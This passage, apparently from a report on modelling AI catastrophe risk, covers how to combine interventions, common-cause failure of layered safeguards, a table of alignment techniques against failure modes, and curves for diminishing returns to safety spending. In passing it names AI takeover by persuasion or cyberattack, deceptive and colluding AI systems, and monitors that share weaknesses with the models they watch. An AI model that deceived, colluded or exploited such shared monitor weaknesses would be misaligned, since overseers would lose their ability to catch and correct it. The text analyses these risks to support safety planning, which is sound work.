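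Adding steps to a model does not always make it more accurate. Murray and colleagues point out that an expert who estimates one broad step can allow for routes that nobody has listed, while a detailed model leaves them out. Experts who estimate narrow steps may also have different mechanisms in mind, so their estimates may combine into an incoherent scenario. If one expert assumes a quiet takeover through persuasion and another assumes a sudden cyberattack, the product of their estimates is not the probability of either scenario.

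A modeler who wants to evaluate one program can save much of this effort by adding detail only around the conditional probabilities it changes. If a program affects only the third of Carlsmith's steps, and works equally well in easy and hard worlds, the probability of the whole chain falls by the same proportion as the probability of that step, so the other five steps could be combined into a single number. The modeler needs more detail where the program works better in some worlds than in others, or where catastrophe can also happen by other pathways.

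Many programs, however, change more than one conditional probability. Alignment research, for example, might also make AI systems more attractive to deploy. In the three-step example, research that lowers the probability of misalignment from 0.4 to 0.32 would leave the probability of catastrophe unchanged if it also raised the probability that someone builds dangerous AI from 0.5 to 0.625.

Delays have mixed effects too. Barrett and Baum note that building the first self-improving AI later would leave more time to make its goals safe, but might also make takeoff faster and harder to contain, because developers would have more powerful hardware by then. Suppose a review board's delay lowers the probability of misalignment from 0.4 to 0.32 but raises the probability of catastrophe given misalignment from 0.5 to 0.6. The risk falls from 10% to 9.6%. A modeler who entered only the first change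 would calculate a risk of 8%, and so report a reduction five times too large.

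## Combining interventions and the assumption of independence

Governments and large funders usually run several programs at once, so a model also needs a rule for their joint effect. Suppose two programs would each halve a 10% risk if they ran alone. Their joint effect depends on which catastrophes each one prevents:

| What the two programs prevent | Joint reduction | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
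| Separate halves of the risk | 100% | 0% |
| Each prevents half of what the other leaves | 75% | 2.5% |
| The same half of the risk | 50% | 5% |

The 75% figure for two programs that each halve the risk assumes that they act independently. If misuse and misalignment each make up half of the risk, a program that prevents all misuse and another that prevents all misalignment together eliminate it. But two teams that develop the same test for deceptive AI prevent the same catastrophes, so the second team does not reduce the risk further.

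In general, if the programs would prevent shares a and b of all catastrophes when run alone, and a share o is common to both, then together they prevent:

a + b − o

If the interventions are independent, the overlap o equals a × b. An analyst who knows nothing about the overlap can still bound it between a lower limit of a + b − 1 or zero, whichever is larger, and an upper limit of the smaller of a and b. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) gives these limits, which Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935.

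For two programs that each prevent 20% of catastrophes, the joint reduction can therefore be anywhere from 20% to 40%, and assuming independence gives 36%. If each prevents 1%, the range is 1% to 2% and independence gives 1.99%. For small programs, assuming independence is almost as optimistic as adding the two effects together.

### What each encoding assumes about a second program

Suppose two programs would each lower a 10% risk to 5% on their own. If the effects are modeled as percentage-point cuts, they add up and remove the risk entirely, as if the programs prevented separate halves of it. If they are modeled as relative reductions, each program halves the remaining risk, which leaves 2.5%. Odds ratios also multiply, but they give a different answer when the risk is high. For two programs that each lower a 90% risk to 45%, combining relative reductions leaves 22.5%, while multiplying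 odds ratios leaves only 6.9%.

A modeler who represents each program's effect as a probability of success times an impact has to decide whether the programs tend to succeed together and how much the catastrophes they prevent overlap. Suppose each of two programs has a 25% chance of preventing 80% of catastrophes, and if both succeed, the second prevents 80% of those that remain after the first. From a 10% baseline risk, the expected reduction is 3.6 percentage points if the successes are independent, 4 points if the programs never succeed together, and 2.4 points if they always do. It falls to 2 points if they always succeed together and prevent the same catastrophes.

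In a chain model, the effects of two programs multiply if the programs act on different steps and neither changes the other's step. The model has no rule for combining the effects of two programs that act on the same step. If each alone would lower the probability of misalignment from 0.4 to 0.2, the modeler has to choose whether both together would lower it to 0, 0.1, 0.2 or a value in between.

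### Programs that need each other

Stopping illegal AI training runs takes both an agency that can detect them and the power to shut them down. A program that provides only one of these might cut the risk by 0%, and the two programs together by 50%. None of the rules above can produce this result, because adding or multiplying two effects of zero gives zero. Fréchet's limits don't apply either, because they assume that each program prevents the same catastrophes whether or not the other is running.

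A chain model can represent this case if it includes detection and enforcement as separate steps. Suppose every catastrophe would come from an illegal training run. The government detects a share m of these runs and stops a share e of the ones it detects, so the remaining risk is proportional to 1 − m × e. Both shares start at 20%, and a program could raise either to 80%.

| Programs in place | Runs stopped | Cut in risk compared with neither |
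|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4% | 0% |
| Monitoring only | 16% | 12.5% |
| Enforcement only | 16% | 12.5% |
| Both | 64% | 62.5% |

A modeler who evaluated each program alone and then assumed independence would predict that the two together would cut the risk by only 23%. A funder who required every grant to cut the risk by at least 20% would reject both programs.

### Safeguards that fail together

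Many interventions add a safeguard on top of existing ones, which engineers call defense in depth. A catastrophe then happens only if every layer fails. If two layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together 1% of the time. But a common cause, such as a power cut that disables both, makes them more likely to fail together.

Reliability engineers often represent this with the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (β) is the share of a layer's failures that come from a cause that disables all the layers at once. If each layer fails with probability q, then:

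joint failure ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If each of two layers fails with probability q = 10%, and a tenth of each layer's failures have a common cause, the common cause makes both fail 1% of the time and independent failures coincide 0.09², or 0.81%, of the time. The layers therefore fail together about 1.8% of the time, nearly twice the 1% that independence predicts.

The common cause matters more as the layers become more reliable. If each layer fails only 1% of the time and β is still 10%, they fail together about 0.11% of the time, 11 times as often as independence predicts. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, points out that even a fairly small common cause can account for most of the probability that two otherwise reliable barriers both fail.

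It also limits what further layers can achieve. With q and β both at 10%, the results are:

| Layers | Joint failure if independent | Joint failure with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

A modeler who assumes independence would estimate that the third layer cuts the risk by 90%, when it actually cuts it by 41%. With three layers in place, adding a fourth would cut the remaining risk by only 6%, while halving β would cut it by 45%, so work on the common cause would be far more useful than another layer.

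*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, divides a common cause into a root cause, such as a design error, and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to it. Coupling factors include shared software, staff, procedures or location. Engineers can weaken them by separating the components or building them differently. For AI safeguards, an obvious coupling factor is that the monitor may be a copy of the model it monitors.

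Estimating β is difficult even for industrial equipment. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes the beta factor as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, that standard has a checklist of 37 questions, which yields a β of 0.5% to 5% for control logic and 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that carry out a shutdown. They report complaints that many questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem somewhat arbitrary. Because these ranges are for industrial equipment, they should not be assumed to hold for AI safeguards.

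The formula also assumes that a common cause always disables every layer, which can be too pessimistic for a varied set of safeguards. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares several models of simultaneous failure, set to agree on how often each pair of components fails together, and finds that they still differ for larger groups. Testing safeguards in pairs therefore can't establish how safe a set of ten is.

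### Hard cases for every safeguard

Safeguards can fail together even if they share no parts and no designers, because some situations are hard for all of them. Suppose two separately built filters each miss 1% of ordinary attacks, which make up nine tenths of the total, and 91% of a rare, difficult kind. Each filter then misses 10% of all attacks. Both miss the same attack 8.3% of the time:

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 0.083

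Assuming independence would give 1%. The filters fail independently within each kind of attack, so the excess over 1% comes entirely from the difference between the two kinds.

Software engineers reached this result in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical systems reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* credits a model by Eckhardt and Lee with showing that different versions cannot fail independently if some inputs are harder than others. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often failed on the same inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that using several versions does improve reliability, but that their failures cannot be assumed to be independent and the degree of dependence is hard to assess.

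Programs written by AI show the same pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment by having five coding agents produce 48 programs using 23 models. Many of the programs shared failures. The paper also cites evidence that different AI models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If that continues, a safety plan in which AI systems check each other could provide less protection as the systems become more dangerous.

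Using different methods helps partly by making common causes of failure rarer. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* shows that software versions built by different methods could also, in theory, fail together less often than if their failures were independent. This happens if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

### Do alignment techniques share failure modes?

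Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to methods for making AI safe. They chose seven techniques and seven failure modes, which they define as conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Then they judged, from the existing literature and their own reasoning, which techniques each condition would threaten. The seven conditions are:

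- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, in money or in lost performance.
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- AI systems become deceptive early in their development.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
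- Models behave well in training but apply what they learned in dangerous ways elsewhere.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate outputs, and training rewards the ones they prefer | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI rates outputs using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI | 6 |
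| Debate | Two AIs argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | An AI explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then train a stronger AI on the results | 2 |

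The first three techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train their models. However, they share five failure modes, and Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these techniques alone carries high risk. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only one condition, dangerous generalization from training, clearly threatens both. That condition also threatens every other technique on the list except Scientist AI.

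These marks are useful for finding gaps, but a modeler cannot turn them into a β because they don't show how likely each condition is or how often a technique fails under it. Two techniques that share six unlikely conditions could fail together less often than two that share a single condition responsible for most of their failures. Some marks are also debatable. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. They call their analysis exploratory and incomplete, and they leave out monitoring and governance, which they consider promising additional layers because these work so differently from the techniques in the table.

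Their main advice for funders is to favor techniques that fail in different conditions from existing ones, often over techniques that are more reliable. Suppose a laboratory already has a safeguard that fails 10% of the time. If a new technique fails only 5% of the time, but always when the safeguard fails too, both fail 5% of the time. If the new technique fails 30% of the time, but independently of the safeguard, both fail only 3% of the time.

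The laboratory must also be able to use both techniques at once. Dung and Mai note that debate and iterated amplification assume a different training process from the usual one, and that nobody knows whether Scientist AI can be combined with it. If two techniques are incompatible, no rule for combining their effects applies, and the laboratory gets only the effect of the one it chooses.

### Uncertainty shared by both layers

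Dependence can also come from what the modeler doesn't know. Suppose that two layers either both fail with probability 0.1 or both fail with probability 0.9, depending on how hard advanced AI is to control, and that the modeler considers the two cases equally likely. Each layer's average probability of failure is 0.5. Multiplying the averages gives a joint failure probability of 25%, but the correct figure is:

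0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41

The layers are not physically connected, and they fail independently of each other whether or not control is hard. But if one layer fails, the modeler learns that control is probably hard. The probability that it is hard rises from 50% to 90%, and the other layer's probability of failure rises from 50% to 82%. Adding a third layer of the same kind would lower the probability that all layers fail from 41% to 36.5%. That is an 11% reduction, compared with the 50% reduction expected if the layers were independent overall.

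The difference between 41% and 25% is the covariance described earlier for chain models. Nuclear engineers call the underlying problem state-of-knowledge correlation. Deng (2018) notes that entering average values into a risk model usually gives about the same result as averaging many simulations, if the simulations omit this correlation. Comparing the two results is a common check, but their agreement is therefore not evidence that the correlation is small. When simulating the two layers, the modeler should decide once per run whether control is easy or hard and use that answer for both.

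### When effectiveness depends on the baseline

Even a model of a single program can contain this mistake if it treats the program's effectiveness as independent of the baseline risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk is 5% and the program would cut it by 40%, and a 50% chance that the risk is 50% and the program would cut it by only 4%. This would make sense if the risk is high because alignment is hard, which would also make research less effective.

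The program removes 2 percentage points in both cases, so the expected cut is 2 points. But the average risk is 27.5% and the average relative reduction is 22%, and multiplying them gives a cut of about 6 points, three times the correct figure. A modeler who wants a single relative reduction should divide the expected cut by the average risk, which gives 7.3%.

If the program instead worked best where the risk was highest, multiplying the averages would understate its effect. If it reduced the 5% risk by 4% and the 50% risk by 40%, the expected cut would be 10.1 percentage points, though both averages are the same as before. This pattern fits the earlier example of a critic who expects a low risk because developers will fix most problems without help.

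The same error occurs when a modeler averages experts' estimates of the risk and of the reduction separately, then multiplies the averages. If one expert believes in a 5% risk and a 40% reduction, and another in a 50% risk and a 4% reduction, both expect the program to lower the risk by 2 percentage points. The modeler should multiply each expert's two numbers first and then average the results. Stating the reductions in percentage points avoids the error in this example because both experts give the same figure.

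### Independence as a default

Rethink Priorities' 2023 cross-cause model draws each parameter independently, except for a few derived from others. Rethink Priorities warned that the correlations it had left out "could reverse our relative assessments" of different projects. For example, it said that projects to reduce existential risk might be more likely to backfire in futures where humanity settles space quickly, which could make their expected value "massively negative".

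Suppose there are two equally likely futures, one worth 1 unit and the other 1,000. A project lowers the risk by one basis point in the less valuable future and raises it by half a basis point in the more valuable one. On average, the project lowers the risk by a quarter of a basis point, and the average future is worth about 500 units. Multiplying these averages gives a gain of 125 basis-point units. The true expected result is a loss of about 250, because the project raises the risk in the future that is worth far more.

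Rethink Priorities nevertheless defended independence as possibly "the best we've got" when nobody has proposed a particular correlation. One reason is that modelling correlations requires more estimates. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten has 45, and that the new parameters needed to describe these correlations may be so uncertain that they are not worth adding. A more formal argument is that independence has the highest entropy of all the ways to combine two known probabilities, meaning that it adds the least information, so any other choice needs a reason.

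Ferson and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence about dependence doesn't justify assuming independence, and that an analyst should calculate a range instead. If two layers each fail 10% of the time, the joint failure rate could be anything from 0% to 10%. An analyst who is sure only that neither layer is more likely to work when the other fails can narrow this to between 1% and 10%. That range reflects what the analyst knows, but it may be too wide for a funder to act on.

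Ferson and colleagues also warn against ignoring small correlations. Doing so is often harmless when estimating the average of a sum, but small correlations can greatly change the probability of rare events such as joint failures. If two layers each fail 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 between their failures raises the joint failure rate from 1% to 1.9%. If each fails 1% of the time, the same correlation multiplies the joint rate by about 11.

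Assuming independence usually makes the estimated risk too low when a catastrophe requires every safeguard to fail, because AI safeguards are more likely to share weaknesses than to offset each other's. It can make the estimate too high when any one of several pathways would be enough to cause a catastrophe. For example, the two 60% pathways in the previous section give a total risk of 84% if they are independent, but 60% if they always occur together.

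Independence is a reasonable default assumption for programs that work through different mechanisms, involve different people and don't depend on the same unknown facts about AI. Modelers have less reason to assume it for several safeguards built on the same AI model, or for any program whose success depends on alignment being easy.

In less clear cases, a modeler can check whether dependence would change the decision before trying to measure it. Jackson and colleagues note that models with very different risk estimates may still rank interventions in the same order, and that this agreement can matter more than the estimates. Suppose a laboratory has two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, and it can either add a third or halve the number of dangerous situations they have to handle. Halving the situations cuts the risk by 50% whatever β is. Adding a third safeguard cuts it by 90% if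 failures are independent, but by less than 50% if β exceeds about 7%. The laboratory therefore only needs to judge whether β is above or below about 7%.

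## Diminishing returns to money and research effort

A program that lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8% for $100 million gives a modeler one point on a curve. To work out what $200 million or $1 billion would buy, the modeler has to choose a shape for the whole curve, R(x), which gives the risk at each level of spending or effort x. Four shapes are common:

- **Constant returns:** R(x) = R₀ − cx. Every dollar removes the same amount of risk, as a fixed price per basis point implies.
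- **Exponential decay to a floor:** R(x) = F + (R₀ − F)e^(−ax). Every dollar removes the same share of the risk that money can still remove. The floor F remains whatever anyone spends.
- **A fixed percentage per doubling:** R(x) = R₀(x/x₀)^(−k), where R₀ is the risk at the present level of effort, x₀. Each doubling of effort cuts the risk by the same share.
- **A threshold:** the risk stays at R₀ until effort reaches a level D, then drops to a lower value and stays there.

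All four can agree about the first $100 million and still disagree widely about larger budgets:

| Shape | $100 million | $200 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant returns | 8% | 6% | 0% |
| Decay to a floor of 5% | 8% | 6.8% | 5.03% |
| 20% per doubling, with $100 million already spent | 8% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| Threshold below $100 million | 8% | 8% | 8% |

### Jones's model of national spending

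Jones uses exponential decay to a floor to ask how much of its GDP a country should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI:

risk(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything. Jones sets it at 1%, as a one-time risk that arrives after ten years. The parameter φ is the share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove. Its baseline value is half, so even unlimited spending would leave a 0.5% risk. Each of N people spends x, and α measures how effective that spending is.

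Few people have any intuition about α, so Jones replaces it with a question: what fraction of the removable risk would a full year of GDP eliminate? The answer, ξ, is also half in the baseline. Each further year's worth of GDP then halves what is left of the removable risk, and after n years' worth the total is:

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ⁿ

In the baseline, Jones recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years' worth of GDP. Since 0.5^1.58 is 0.334, the remaining risk is 0.5% + 0.167%, or 0.67%, which matches the figure Jones reports.

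Returns diminish slowly at first. Spending 1% of GDP a year for the decade reduces risk by 0.0335 percentage points. A second 1% reduces it by a further 0.0312 points, and the sixteenth by 0.0118.

The recommended spending depends heavily on φ and ξ, which Jones chose without data and then varied:

| Case | Spending per year | Remaining risk | Share of removable risk eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
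| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% | 67% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% | 33% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% | 76% |
| A year of GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | 15% |
| A year of GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% | 87% |

Spending falls below the 15.8% baseline when money does little to reduce risk, because it buys too little. Spending also falls below the baseline when money works very well, because most of the removable risk is gone before spending reaches that level.

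Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn parameters. On average, the optimal spending to reduce the risk was 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about 65% of simulations. In 33.1% of them it was zero, mostly because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

### A problem with the recommended spending

The remaining risks follow from Jones's formula, but the recommended spending appears to result from an accounting error. A person with Jones's average consumption of $56,000 who gives up 15.8% of it for ten years pays about $88,000 to reduce their risk of death by 0.33 percentage points. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $33,000.

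Solving Jones's equation gives 15.8%, but only because it uses ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk and one year to calculate the cost. If both sides cover ten years, even the first 1% isn't worth spending, because it costs $5,600 and the cut in risk is worth about $3,350. The best policy in the baseline case is then to spend nothing. Of the twelve cases that Jones tabulates, only the one that values future generations would still justify any spending. The share of simulations in which the best policy is to spend nothing would also be higher than a third.

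With a 5% risk instead of 1%, and Jones's other baseline values, the corrected calculation still recommends spending about 8% of GDP a year on AI safety, so it doesn't show that such spending is wasteful. But the correction removes most of the model's support for Jones's claim that large spending is justified even if the risk is quite low and future generations aren't counted.

### A fixed percentage per doubling

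People who fund or do research often guess at what doubling the effort would achieve. If each doubling cuts the risk by a share r, then n doublings leave a share (1 − r)ⁿ. Going from effort E₀ to E takes log₂(E/E₀) doublings, so:

R = R₀ × (1 − r)^log₂(E/E₀) = R₀ × (E/E₀)^(−k), where k = −log₂(1 − r)

| Cut per doubling | k | Cut from ten times the effort | Effort needed to halve the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
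| 5% | 0.074 | 16% | About 11,700 times as much |
| 10% | 0.152 | 30% | About 96 times as much |

A small disagreement about r therefore leads to a very large disagreement about what it would take to make AI safe. The career calculator discussed earlier uses 5% by default, but nobody has measured this figure.

In that calculator, E is cumulative research effort, so doubling it is different from doubling the annual budget. Suppose a field has spent $1 billion so far and spends $200 million a year. After five years the total has doubled to $2 billion, and at 5% per doubling the risk has fallen by 5%. If donors double the budget to $400 million a year, the total reaches $3 billion instead, and the extra $1 billion lowers the risk by a further 3%.

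### Comparing elasticities

The exponent k is the elasticity of risk, the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in effort. At the recommended spending, Jones reports an elasticity of 0.275 in the baseline, and a range from 0.058 when only 20% of the risk is removable to 0.70 when 80% is. Jones may therefore look nearly four times as optimistic as someone who assumes that each doubling of effort cuts risk by 5%, which implies an elasticity of 0.074.

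Comparing Jones's elasticity with the per-doubling rule is misleading, because the elasticity describes the effect of spending within one decade, starting from zero, and it changes with the amount spent. In the baseline, it is close to zero at very low spending, reaches 0.033 at 1% of GDP, peaks at 0.28 near 18%, and falls to about 0.1 at 50%. For a field that spends 0.001% of GDP, doubling the budget cuts the risk by 0.0035% under Jones's formula and by 5% under the per-doubling rule. A 5% cut under Jones's formula would require the country to spend about 1.5% of GDP a year for the whole decade.

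At the budgets AI safety donors deal with, Jones's curve is by far the more pessimistic of the two. By Jones's formula, a modeler who applies the 0.275 to a small field overstates the effect of a grant thousands of times.

Money and research effort can also grow at different rates. If doubling a field's budget produces only 41% more research because salaries rise, an elasticity of 0.074 with respect to research effort is equivalent to 0.037 with respect to money.

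### Faster learning and longer learning

Some models separate the speed of research from the knowledge it builds up. In Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a laboratory spends 5% of its computing power on safety research by default. Half of its learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power, because it comes from things like studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that goes to safety. The speed of learning, relative to the default, is:

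0.5 + 0.5 × √(share / 5%)

Doubling safety research's share of computing power from the default 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth. Giving safety research all the computing power, 20 times the default, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

Gan measures knowledge by the protection it provides, so a fixed amount of new knowledge always halves the hazard. Each halving takes about eight months at the default share of computing power, 6.7 months at a 10% share, and 2.9 months with all the computing power. Returns to computing power therefore diminish steeply, but returns to time do not, because each further eight months at the default share halves the hazard again.

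The effect of doubling the safety share in this model therefore depends on how long the doubling lasts. It lowers the later hazard by about 2% if it lasts one month and by 27% if it lasts 18 months.

Evidence from other fields suggests that steady halving is optimistic. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* measures research productivity, the progress from a given research effort, and finds that it fell by about 6.8% a year for computer chips and 5% a year for crop yields. At 6.8% a year, the same effort achieves half as much after ten years. AI safety might differ, since AI can help with the research. Gan cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who argues that recent AI models have greatly increased what safety researchers can achieve, but Gan notes that this argument provides no number a regulator could rely on.

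### Problems that must be solved outright

Partial progress on alignment may have little value. A method that works on nine systems out of ten gives little protection if the tenth can take control. If only a full solution works and it costs $1 billion, the first $900 million prevents no catastrophes, and the last $100 million prevents all those that the solution can prevent. Returns then increase instead of diminishing, and a funder with $300 million should contribute only if others are likely to supply the rest.

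Regulation can also create a threshold. In Gan's model of a legal ceiling on monthly hazard, the most advanced AI would have about 57 times the permitted hazard without any safety research. Meeting the ceiling requires halving the hazard 5.8 times, which takes at least 17.2 months even with all computing power devoted to safety. A laboratory that achieves only five halvings has removed 97% of the hazard but still can't legally finish development.

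The main reply to the argument for increasing returns is that nobody knows where the threshold is. It comes from Cotton-Barratt's 2014 Oxford talk, *Prioritising under uncertainty*, and from a series of essays on how to choose between research problems. Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem is completely solved once people have put in D resources, and not at all before. For many research problems, people can't estimate D even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating people as this uncertain if, for every amount X, they would give at most a 30% chance that D lies between X and 10X.

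A simple way to represent such ignorance is to treat every doubling within some range as equally likely to contain the threshold. If the range runs from a to b, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is:

log(z/a) / log(b/a)

If a solution could cost anywhere from $10 million to $100 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely, then each tenfold increase in spending adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5. Going from $10 million to $20 million helps as much as going from $10 billion to $20 billion, which costs a thousand times more. Success still requires spending to reach a threshold, but the expected returns diminish smoothly, following the logarithmic rule that many funders now use.

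The same reasoning can produce the fixed percentage reduction in risk per doubling of effort. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the problem is still unsolved at effort E is (E/E₀)^(−α). If catastrophe happens exactly when the problem remains unsolved, this is the per-doubling curve with k equal to α. Someone who assumes a 5% reduction per doubling could therefore believe the problem is all-or-nothing but be very unsure how hard it is.

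The two versions differ in how repeated failure affects the chance of later success. With a range that ends at $100 billion, the chance of success in the next doubling of spending rises from 7.5% at the start to 15% after $1 billion of failed work and 30% after $10 billion, because the model assumes that a solution exists below $100 billion. With the Pareto distribution, the chance stays the same at every doubling.

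### When uncertainty does not smooth the curve

Greater uncertainty about the cost smooths the curve more. Suppose the median estimate of the cost is $1 billion, and beliefs about the cost form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, returns per dollar increase only over the first $5 million and diminish from then on. With a standard deviation of a factor of 1.28, they increase over the first $940 million.

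Cotton-Barratt gives two cases in which the rule fails because people know enough about the task. In the first, part of the task predictably requires 1,000 units and the rest is unpredictable, so investing less than 1,000 achieves nothing. In the second, a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 units, so the chance of success jumps when investment reaches that level. An international inspectorate for AI chips might resemble the first case, because it needs trained inspectors and access to data centers before it can verify anything.

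Returns can also increase despite great uncertainty if safety requires solving several problems. Suppose there are three, and each doubling of the money spent on a problem adds 10 percentage points to the chance of solving it. If the chances are independent, the chance of solving all three is 0.1% after one doubling, 0.8% after two, 2.7% after three and 12.5% after five. The gain per dollar rises through the third doubling and then falls.

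### A field with many problems

Cotton-Barratt argues that a research field should show logarithmic returns even in hindsight, because it usually works on many problems at once. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems range widely in difficulty, that harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Suppose ten problems cost between $1 million and $10 million each, and ten more cost between $10 million and $100 million each. Researchers who start with the easiest problems will solve the first ten for a tenth of what the next ten cost, and get about the same total benefit from each group.

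Cotton-Barratt finds roughly logarithmic returns in two opposite cases. In the first, researchers know the value and difficulty of every problem and start with those that offer the best value for money. In the second, they know neither and work on all the problems in parallel, and marginal returns decline somewhat more slowly. In one example with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, the logarithmic rule predicts that marginal returns at 1,000 units of effort will be a fifth of those at 200 units, while parallel work gives about a quarter.

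In *Part 4*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compares the rule with data on drug approvals, industrial costs, quality of life and the history of research, and finds support for it. None of these data concern preventing a catastrophe. The assumption that no single discovery dominates is also doubtful for AI safety, where one reliable alignment method might be worth more than everything else in the field.

If the logarithmic rule holds, problems cannot differ much in how they respond to money. When the possible difficulties span a factor of 1,000, each doubling of spending solves 10% of the problem in expectation, and when they span a factor of a million, it solves 5%. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* draws a similar conclusion about causes. Someone who says that one cause is 100 times as tractable as another is claiming that the first is unusually easy,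 that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the second.

This may explain why many people find guesses of 5% or 10% per doubling reasonable, but it doesn't make those guesses evidence about AI. They describe how ignorant we are about a problem, assuming it can be solved. A 50% chance that no amount of research would work halves the expected gain from each doubling.

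### Hazard functions in growth economics

Economists who study growth and existential risk need a formula for how wealth and safety work together affect the hazard. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, uses:

hazard = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β)

C is the economy's total output of consumption goods, H is its total output of safety goods, such as pollution controls or secure laboratories, and δ̄ sets the overall level of hazard. The exponent ε is the percentage rise in hazard from 1% more consumption, and the exponent β (unrelated to the beta factor for shared failures) is the percentage fall from 1% more safety goods. With consumption held fixed, this is the same per-doubling curve as before, and a β of 0.074 means that each doubling of safety goods cuts hazard by 5%.

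If consumption and safety spending both double, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ε − β). An economy that always spends the same share on safety therefore becomes safer as it grows if β is larger than ε, and more dangerous if β is smaller. If doubling safety spending cuts the hazard by 5%, and doubling consumption raises it by more than about 5.3%, safety spending has to grow faster than the economy just to keep the hazard constant.

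A later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, uses a different formula:

hazard = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which sets how much people could consume, and x is the share of it that they do consume. They give up the rest, 1 − x, for safety, either by paying for protection or by forgoing dangerous products. The model imposes three conditions on the exponents:

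- α is above 0, so better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same.
- β is greater than α, so a richer society can lower the hazard without consuming less than before.
- β is greater than 1, so each further sacrifice reduces the hazard by less than the one before.

To support the last condition, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley's proposed package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI. It costs about 0.064% of the world's consumption over a decade and is estimated to remove at least 5.4% of the risk. At that rate, 1.2% of consumption would remove all of it, so returns must diminish at some point. This argument holds even if the estimate is 80 times too optimistic.

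The same figures imply that β is above 86.7, though this bound is only as well supported as the Shulman and Thornley estimate it comes from. At a β of 86.7, giving up 1% of consumption would cut the hazard by 58%, whereas 1% of GDP cuts the risk by 3.3% in Jones's baseline. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a β of 2 in their main simulation, partly to make the graph clearer. With that value, the cut is 2%.

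When β is above α, the hazard in the model can rise and then fall. Poor societies accept danger in exchange for growth, while rich ones already consume so much that they prefer to buy safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the latest version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero. This result applies to technology in general, assumes that policy responds sensibly to danger, and doesn't imply that faster AI development would be safer.

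### Very small and very large budgets

Modelers usually choose a curve because it seems reasonable for moderate changes in spending. The curves behave very differently at the extremes:

| Shape | Effect of the first dollar | Effect of unlimited spending |
|---|---|---|
| Constant returns | The same as any other dollar | Risk falls below zero |
| Decay to a floor | Limited, but larger than any later dollar's | Risk approaches the floor |
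| Fixed percentage per doubling | Infinite | Risk approaches zero, very slowly |
| Known threshold | None, unless the threshold is tiny | None beyond the threshold |

The shape of the curve near zero spending can determine whether any spending is worthwhile in a model. Under the per-doubling curve, some spending is always worthwhile because the first dollar has an unlimited effect. Under Jones's curve, the first dollar may produce less than a dollar of benefit, so optimal spending can be zero.

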